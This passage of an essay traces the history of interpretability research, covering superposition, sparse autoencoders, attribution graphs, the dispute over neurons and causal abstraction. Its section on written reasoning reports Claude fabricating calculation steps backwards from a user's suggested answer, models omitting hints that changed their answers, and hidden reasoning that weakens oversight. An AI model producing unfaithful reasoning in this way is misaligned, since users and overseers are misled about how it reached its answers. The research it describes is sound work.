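| Features present | Activity of the two units | Totals for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
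|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. When two features occur together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. Someone examining one unit at a time would find only mixtures of features. The first unit is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two, and no unit stands for feature 2.

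Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is either on or off, and is on with probability p regardless of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two are on and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The obvious alternative gives features 1 and 2 a unit each and always outputs p for feature 3, with an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is on 5% of the time, the average errors are about 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for the alternative. If each is on half the time, they are 0.56 and 0.25. The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below one third.

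Elhage and colleagues found similar switches in networks they trained. A network with two units and five features of unequal importance kept only the two most important when features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), superposition occurs when far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features.

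Hinton's family-tree network represented similar people with similar patterns. Features in superposition, however, can share units just because they rarely occur together, so knowing that a neuron responds to one feature may not help identify the others. Elhage and colleagues knew the right features in advance because they had made the data, and they stressed that it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks.

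### Separating the mixture

If a layer does contain such mixtures, another network might separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activity h of one layer, turns it into a much longer list f, and rebuilds h from f. Training reduces the total

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity and no entry of f can be negative. The first part rewards accurate copying. The second charges for every active entry, so most entries are zero for any one input. Given the activity (−0.5, 0.87), a successful autoencoder for the triangle would turn on only the entry for feature 2. People, or another language model, then name each entry from the inputs that activate it.

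In 2023 Anthropic researchers used this method to split the 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. The next year the company extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. When researchers greatly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started describing itself as the bridge. This was an intervention in Pearl's sense. It showed that the feature could affect the model's behaviour, which researchers can't establish just by listing the texts that activate it.

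The method doesn't necessarily recover the features a network uses. Suppose features 1 and 2 of the triangle often occur together, producing the activity (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can describe this with one unit of each, for a total penalty of 2. If it has a spare entry pointing in that direction, one unit of that entry is enough, which halves the penalty. Training therefore favours a combined feature that isn't one of the network's original three.

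Partly for these reasons, Hu and colleagues regard the features as one of several possible descriptions of a layer's activity. They cite work in which autoencoders trained from different random starts found different individual features, although each set as a whole covered much the same directions.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had found this problem in some saliency maps in 2018, and Elman had not checked his trees for it in 1990. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used standard statistics to find regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues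 want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

### From Dallas to Austin

Knowing the features in one layer doesn't show how a model gets from that layer to the next. Transformers, the current type of language model, alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions in the text and MLPs as processing the information at each position.

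*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduced attribution graphs, which show how features lead to one another and to the answer for a particular prompt. To draw one, the researchers proceed roughly as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It works through sparse features, like an autoencoder, but predicts what the MLPs will output instead of copying their activity.
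2. Substitute it for the MLPs to form a "replacement model".
3. Run the prompt through the original model. Record where attention moved information and how far the transcoder's output was off at each point, and hold both fixed. The replacement now gives exactly the original answer on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer.
5. Remove the weak connections, and group and name the features that remain.

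*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its opening example, the model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph includes an intermediate step through Texas, although the model could have learned the answer as a single fact. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and the two groups together favour "Austin". A weaker path also runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

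The researchers treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded on another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Unlike Elman's plots, this test shows that the model uses the intermediate step and that the step carries the information its name suggests. *circuit-tracer*, a free program, lets other people run the same kind of test on open models.

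The researchers reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they don't show how the model handles a typical prompt. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, the largest replacement model's top prediction for the next piece of text matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. Step 3 hides this gap by adding the errors back in. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* points out that this correction preserves the original outputs but is itself unexplained. The first graphs also took attention as given and didn't explain why it moved information where it did. Kamath and colleagues set out to add that explanation.

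A transcoder is a surrogate model, and it can give the right answers by the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small logical network whose steps were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, which the usual penalty on active features encouraged. Similarly, a graph could show Dallas leading directly to Austin when the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two types of transcoder sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. The California experiment provides evidence against this kind of error for one step of one prompt.

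### The dispute over neurons

Autoencoders and transcoders are worth training only if neurons are hard to interpret directly. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. In July 2026, the standard view was still that neurons are hard to interpret, which Sawant and Krejčí attributed to superposition.

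In October, Cammarata, who had found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. The superposition explanation requires some later neuron to combine the signals from the dog neurons and recover "car", but Cammarata reports that none does. By this account, the spread of the car signal was ordinary generalisation, and nobody has published a second circuit like it.

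Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If neurons mix concepts because a network is short of space, smaller networks should contain more unrelated mixtures. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons in small ones covered broader categories instead. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, which a larger network would divide among several neurons. The size experiment is the best evidence in the essay because the two accounts predict different results.

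The evidence for language models is less complete. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then during training came to respond to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one concept that branched, but someone who saw only the trained neuron might well count two unrelated meanings.

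Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

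A model can be sparse in this sense and still have too many active neurons for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many as the smallest for each piece of text.

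In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to a model's output, as Sanger had done in 1989. One neuron they examined is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the answer "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

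This figure is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it measures what a neuron adds, not what activates it. Someone who knows what the "John" neuron adds can predict its effect on an answer, but not which subjects will activate it. Shone and Dunlap also confirm that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

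One can also accept that polysemantic neurons exist but doubt that superposition causes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they also form in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition. Cammarata's experiments suggest that much of the mixing in InceptionV1 came from the network's design.

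The 2026 results make neurons look far more useful than they did in 2023, when Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of a small model's neurons and the median score was 0 out of 14. The models and tools have both changed since then, so the improvement isn't a discovery about neurons alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons' practical value by selecting some to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

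### When a readable unit is not yet a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that finding a neuron or autoencoder feature that people can interpret is only the start of an explanation. Researchers must also show that the network uses the information it carries, what the unit does with that information, and how it works with other units. Switching a unit off and seeing the answer change shows only that the unit matters.

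The two staircase lamp networks illustrate the difference. Removing the hidden unit breaks both networks, so the failure alone doesn't distinguish them. But the first network, without its "both" unit, wrongly lights the lamp when both switches are up, while the second, without its "either" unit, leaves the lamp off when only one switch is up. A researcher who predicted which cases would fail could tell what the unit had been doing.

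Large models are harder to test in this way because other parts may compensate for the damage. When researchers remove one of the units that control attention, later layers sometimes partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing a region may also disrupt other regions that depend on it, so the size of the immediate effect is a poor measure of what the region itself contributes.

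### Reasoning that the model writes down

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, as physicians could ask MYCIN, and get a reply in fluent English without examining the model's neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described adding the units and carrying the one, which is how people explain addition but not how the model had found the answer.

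Chain of thought looks more like a trace because the model writes this reasoning before it answers. But MYCIN's trace recorded the rules the program actually used, whereas a language model produces its reasoning like any other text, one piece at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text matches the computation. Each piece does become part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text to work out its answer, as a person uses notes on paper. MYCIN never used its English translations this way. Researchers have to test whether a language model is using its written reasoning in a given case.

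In one test that looked inside the model, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude to round 5 × cos(23423) down to a whole number, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed with the user. The cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. The attribution graph showed that Claude had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, described this as deciding on the result and then finding steps that lead to it.

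Wick and Thompson's REX also built its explanations separately from the program's reasoning, but its designers were open about this. Here the written steps look like the calculation itself, and a reader who checked that 5 × 0.8 = 4 would find no mistake.

Other tests need only the model's inputs and outputs. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so they hadn't simply been cut short.

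These figures don't mean that the rest of the text was false, and a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it. Later in 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a similar test with clues that required a lot of reasoning to use. The models nearly always worked through the clue in their written reasoning, presumably because they couldn't have used it otherwise. A chain of thought therefore seems most informative about steps that are too hard for the model to do without writing them out.

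How much a model can reason without writing it down has become an important question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a way to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words at any moment. By measuring and changing these concepts, they found reasoning that never appeared in the model's output. In November 2026 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If this continues, METR's reassuring result will apply to fewer tasks over time. In December the UK AI Security Institute concluded that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee, and that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

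## What later researchers took from the earlier work

Shone and Dunlap's way of judging neurons resembles Sanger's, but this doesn't show that they learned it from Sanger, because people who face the same problem often find the same answer. A citation would be better evidence, as would a person who worked on both projects or a method that one group took from another. Even a citation isn't proof, since researchers often discover earlier work after finishing their own and then cite it as related work.

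### From TREPAN to LIME and distillation

Craven and Shavlik's paper on TREPAN is the oldest of the 29 works that Ribeiro and colleagues cite in their paper on LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues group it with two other surrogate methods and argue that LIME's narrower task is more feasible. They also complain that earlier approaches ignored how much a person can absorb. That is unfair in TREPAN's case, because its trees stopped at 15 tests.

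Craven (1996) noted that TREPAN can work with any kind of model, an ability it also shares with LIME. LIME's related-work section cites TREPAN as a forerunner, but that citation can't show that the idea came from TREPAN.

The connection to distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, is less direct. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credit Caruana's group with pioneering the approach and don't mention Craven and Shavlik. But Caruana's group knew about TREPAN and included it in the reference list of *Model compression* (2006), their paper on copying large collections of models.

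The method changed along the way. TREPAN learned only which class the network chose, while distillation also uses the probabilities of the classes it rejected. A network that recognises a BMW may consider a garbage truck very unlikely and a carrot far more unlikely still, which reveals something about how it groups objects. To make such small probabilities matter in training, Hinton and colleagues divide each class's score z by a "temperature" T:

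qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If the scores for car, truck and carrot are 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At T = 3 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to copy the large network's probabilities. In another run, the examples used for copying contained no 3s, yet the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers adjusted one constant. Copying evidently passed on much of how the large network generalised, but it did not make that knowledge readable, which had been the purpose of TREPAN.

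### Pearl's interventions inside a network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out the steps of a causal model that a person has written down. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z:

1. State a causal model. Perhaps the network first computes x + y and then adds z.
2. Choose a place in the network that might hold x + y.
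3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activity at that place with the activity from a run on (4, 5, 6). This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same change in the causal model, by setting x + y to 4 + 5 = 9. The model now gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should too.
5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs. If the place fails, try another.

This example shows why step 5 is necessary. If the chosen place actually held y + z, the network would compute 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the activity from a run on (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two possibilities.

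| What the place holds | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| Something the network doesn't use | 6 | 6 |

If each number is a single digit, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to check.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. The network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the steps of a logical model of the task. The other, a recurrent network, was right only 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

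Pearl's distinction between observing a variable and setting it explains this method's advantage over a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activity. A probe only observes that activity, so it can find information that the network never uses. The 2021 paper includes a small network built to demonstrate this.

Citations in later papers show Pearl's influence. The 2021 paper builds on several theorists of causal abstraction, including Joseph Halpern, who had written with Pearl about causal explanation in 2005. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents a companion method that trains a network to follow a given causal model, and cites Pearl as a source for its account of interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also cite Pearl when they define an intervention in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

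Later researchers kept Pearl's interventions but had no use for the probabilities that INSITE and similar programs had tried to explain, because the neural networks they study always give the same result for the same input. Researchers can also measure and set every unit in a network, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy.

In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues also treat LIME as a special case of causal abstraction, in which the simpler model has only an input and an output. This puts surrogate models and interchange interventions into one theory, but they made the connection after LIME was developed, and LIME did not come from Pearl's work.

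### Distributed representations and superposition

Researchers who study superposition know that it resembles the distributed representations of the 1980s. In a 2023 note, Olah called distributed representations a classic idea and discussed superposition as one form they can take. Geiger and colleagues cite a 1986 work by Smolensky when they discuss concepts that share units, and they extended the theory of causal abstraction to cover this case.

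The idea of superposition has a recognised precedent in the work of Hinton and Smolensky, but the main tool for separating superposed concepts, the sparse autoencoder, came mostly from the study of vision. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders build directly on sparse coding, which represents each input with a few active elements from a large set. They trace sparse coding to a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used it to explain how the brain's visual system might represent natural images. They also list a work from 2000 co-written by Sejnowski, who had clustered NETtalk's hidden units in the 1980s.

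Barez and colleagues describe the link between automata and circuits more cautiously. They claim a resemblance, writing that recent studies of circuits in language models "resonate with" the automata that Giles and Omlin extracted from recurrent networks, but they do not say that the recent studies grew out of that work.

### Clancey's return

Expert-system explanation has the clearest personal link to later work because Clancey helped write the literature review for DARPA's programme. The review, by Mueller and colleagues, discusses MYCIN, XPLAIN and REX at length. But the programme's technical teams mostly used newer tools from machine learning, and later researchers took up the older researchers' questions more than their methods.

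The review divides explanation systems into three generations. The first, which included programs such as MYCIN, restated the rules the programs used. Second-generation systems were meant to take account of the user's knowledge and goals, and the third generation, from the mid-2010s, explained machine learning. Mueller and colleagues call the roughly two decades before the third generation an "Explainability Winter". The name suits expert systems better than neural networks, since TREPAN and Thrun's 1995 work on rule extraction both date from the early part of this period, although the review lists them with the third generation.

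Mueller and colleagues predicted that the third generation of explanation systems would have to relearn many old lessons. One concerned models of the user. Most of the newer systems ignored what their users knew, although tutoring programs had already developed such models further than other systems had. In a 1995 test, apprentices with three years' experience trained on SHERLOCK, a program that taught fault-finding in electronic circuits, and then outperformed technicians with ten or more years' experience. About 25 hours with the program was equivalent to some four years on the job. The researcher who ran the test credited realistic practice, so the result doesn't show how much the model of the user contributed.

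Researchers also had to revive user studies. Suermondt and Cooper had run a controlled trial in 1992, but many developers of saliency maps judged them by eye. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with users, and one of their experiments closely resembled earlier work on TEIRESIAS, which helped experts correct MYCIN's rules. Ten people with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations of the faulty classifier of religious posts and marked words it should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and showed the results to new participants, for three rounds in all. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, and the classifiers became much more accurate on web pages the participants had never seen. None of the 29 works that Ribeiro and colleagues cite is about explanation in expert systems, so they probably arrived at this experiment independently.

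The demand for justification has been harder to revive. Swartout could recover the reason for a step in a program because a person had supplied it, but nobody supplies a reason for a weight in a trained network. The nearest modern equivalent is training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples affected an answer. Like XPLAIN's record of how it wrote a program, this explains where a behaviour came from. But it produces only a list of examples, and a physician who wants to know why a drug is dangerous would still have to work out what the examples have in common.

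### Who rediscovered what

The sharpest dispute about lineage concerns a much shorter period. When Olah's colleagues turned from images to language models in 2021, language researchers were already looking inside neural networks. Language researchers had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and their main conference had added a separate track for it in 2020. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how a second community grew up alongside them. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated research on image networks. Many of the people who took up the term came from outside language research, often because they feared that AI could endanger humanity. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where many language researchers never saw their work.

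When the two groups met, the language researchers complained that the newcomers were presenting known methods as new. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Earlier work on activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another, was also overlooked. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited the method to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that two groups, one of them Geiger's, had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

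The defenders replied that their more detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Their best example is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because one attention head looks for an earlier "A" and, with the help of another head, finds what came after it. Language researchers had already described what single heads did, but Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how pairs work together went further.

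The reply is convincing for induction heads but not for probing or patching, where the methods were largely the same as in the earlier work. Ignoring that work also caused practical problems. By 2019 language researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so they knew such methods needed a baseline. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues were still making much the same criticism of sparse autoencoders.

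The two groups have since grown closer, partly because many language researchers adopted the newcomers' label, "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that grants and student interest encouraged them to adopt it. As a result, calling a study "mechanistic" can now mean that it establishes causes, that it looks inside a model at all, or only that its authors belong to a certain community.

### Where each history begins

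Published histories of explanation start in very different places, and the authors' own interests account for much of the difference.

| History | Where it begins | Authors' main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Confalonieri and colleagues | Expert systems | Symbolic knowledge, machine learning and recommender systems |
| Bau | Lovelace and Turing | Machine learning |
| Barez and colleagues | Neural networks of the 1960s and 1980s | The internal workings of neural networks |

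Confalonieri and colleagues end their history with systems that combine neural networks and symbolic knowledge, which they consider a promising way to explain AI. These systems look like a natural next step because the history begins with expert systems.

Bau separates statisticians, who built models that people could read, from the more psychologically minded researchers who analysed neural networks after training. This division works well for learned models but doesn't cover MYCIN or XPLAIN, whose rules came from people. Bau also writes that the pioneers of symbolic AI "had closed their eyes" to the challenge of interpretability. That is harsh on Clancey and Swartout, who spent years trying to explain symbolic programs, but fairer as a comment on learned systems.

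Barez and colleagues include the language researchers in their history of mechanistic interpretability, along with Hinton, Elman, Giles and Omlin. Saphra co-wrote the paper, which may help explain its broad view. Their claim is reasonable if it means that these people studied the same problem, but there is much weaker evidence that later researchers learned methods from them.

Other researchers start from philosophy. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who work in a department of artificial intelligence, begin with philosophical accounts of mechanisms because they set out to define what makes an explanation mechanistic. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, go back to Aristotle. They argue that philosophy of science and AI independently moved from explanations based on logical deduction to explanations based on probability.

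The comparison is rightly presented as a parallel and not as influence, but the pattern fits AI only loosely. It places MYCIN at the deductive end, although MYCIN weighed uncertain evidence with certainty factors. Causal abstraction doesn't fit well either, because it is one of the newest methods and uses no probabilities.
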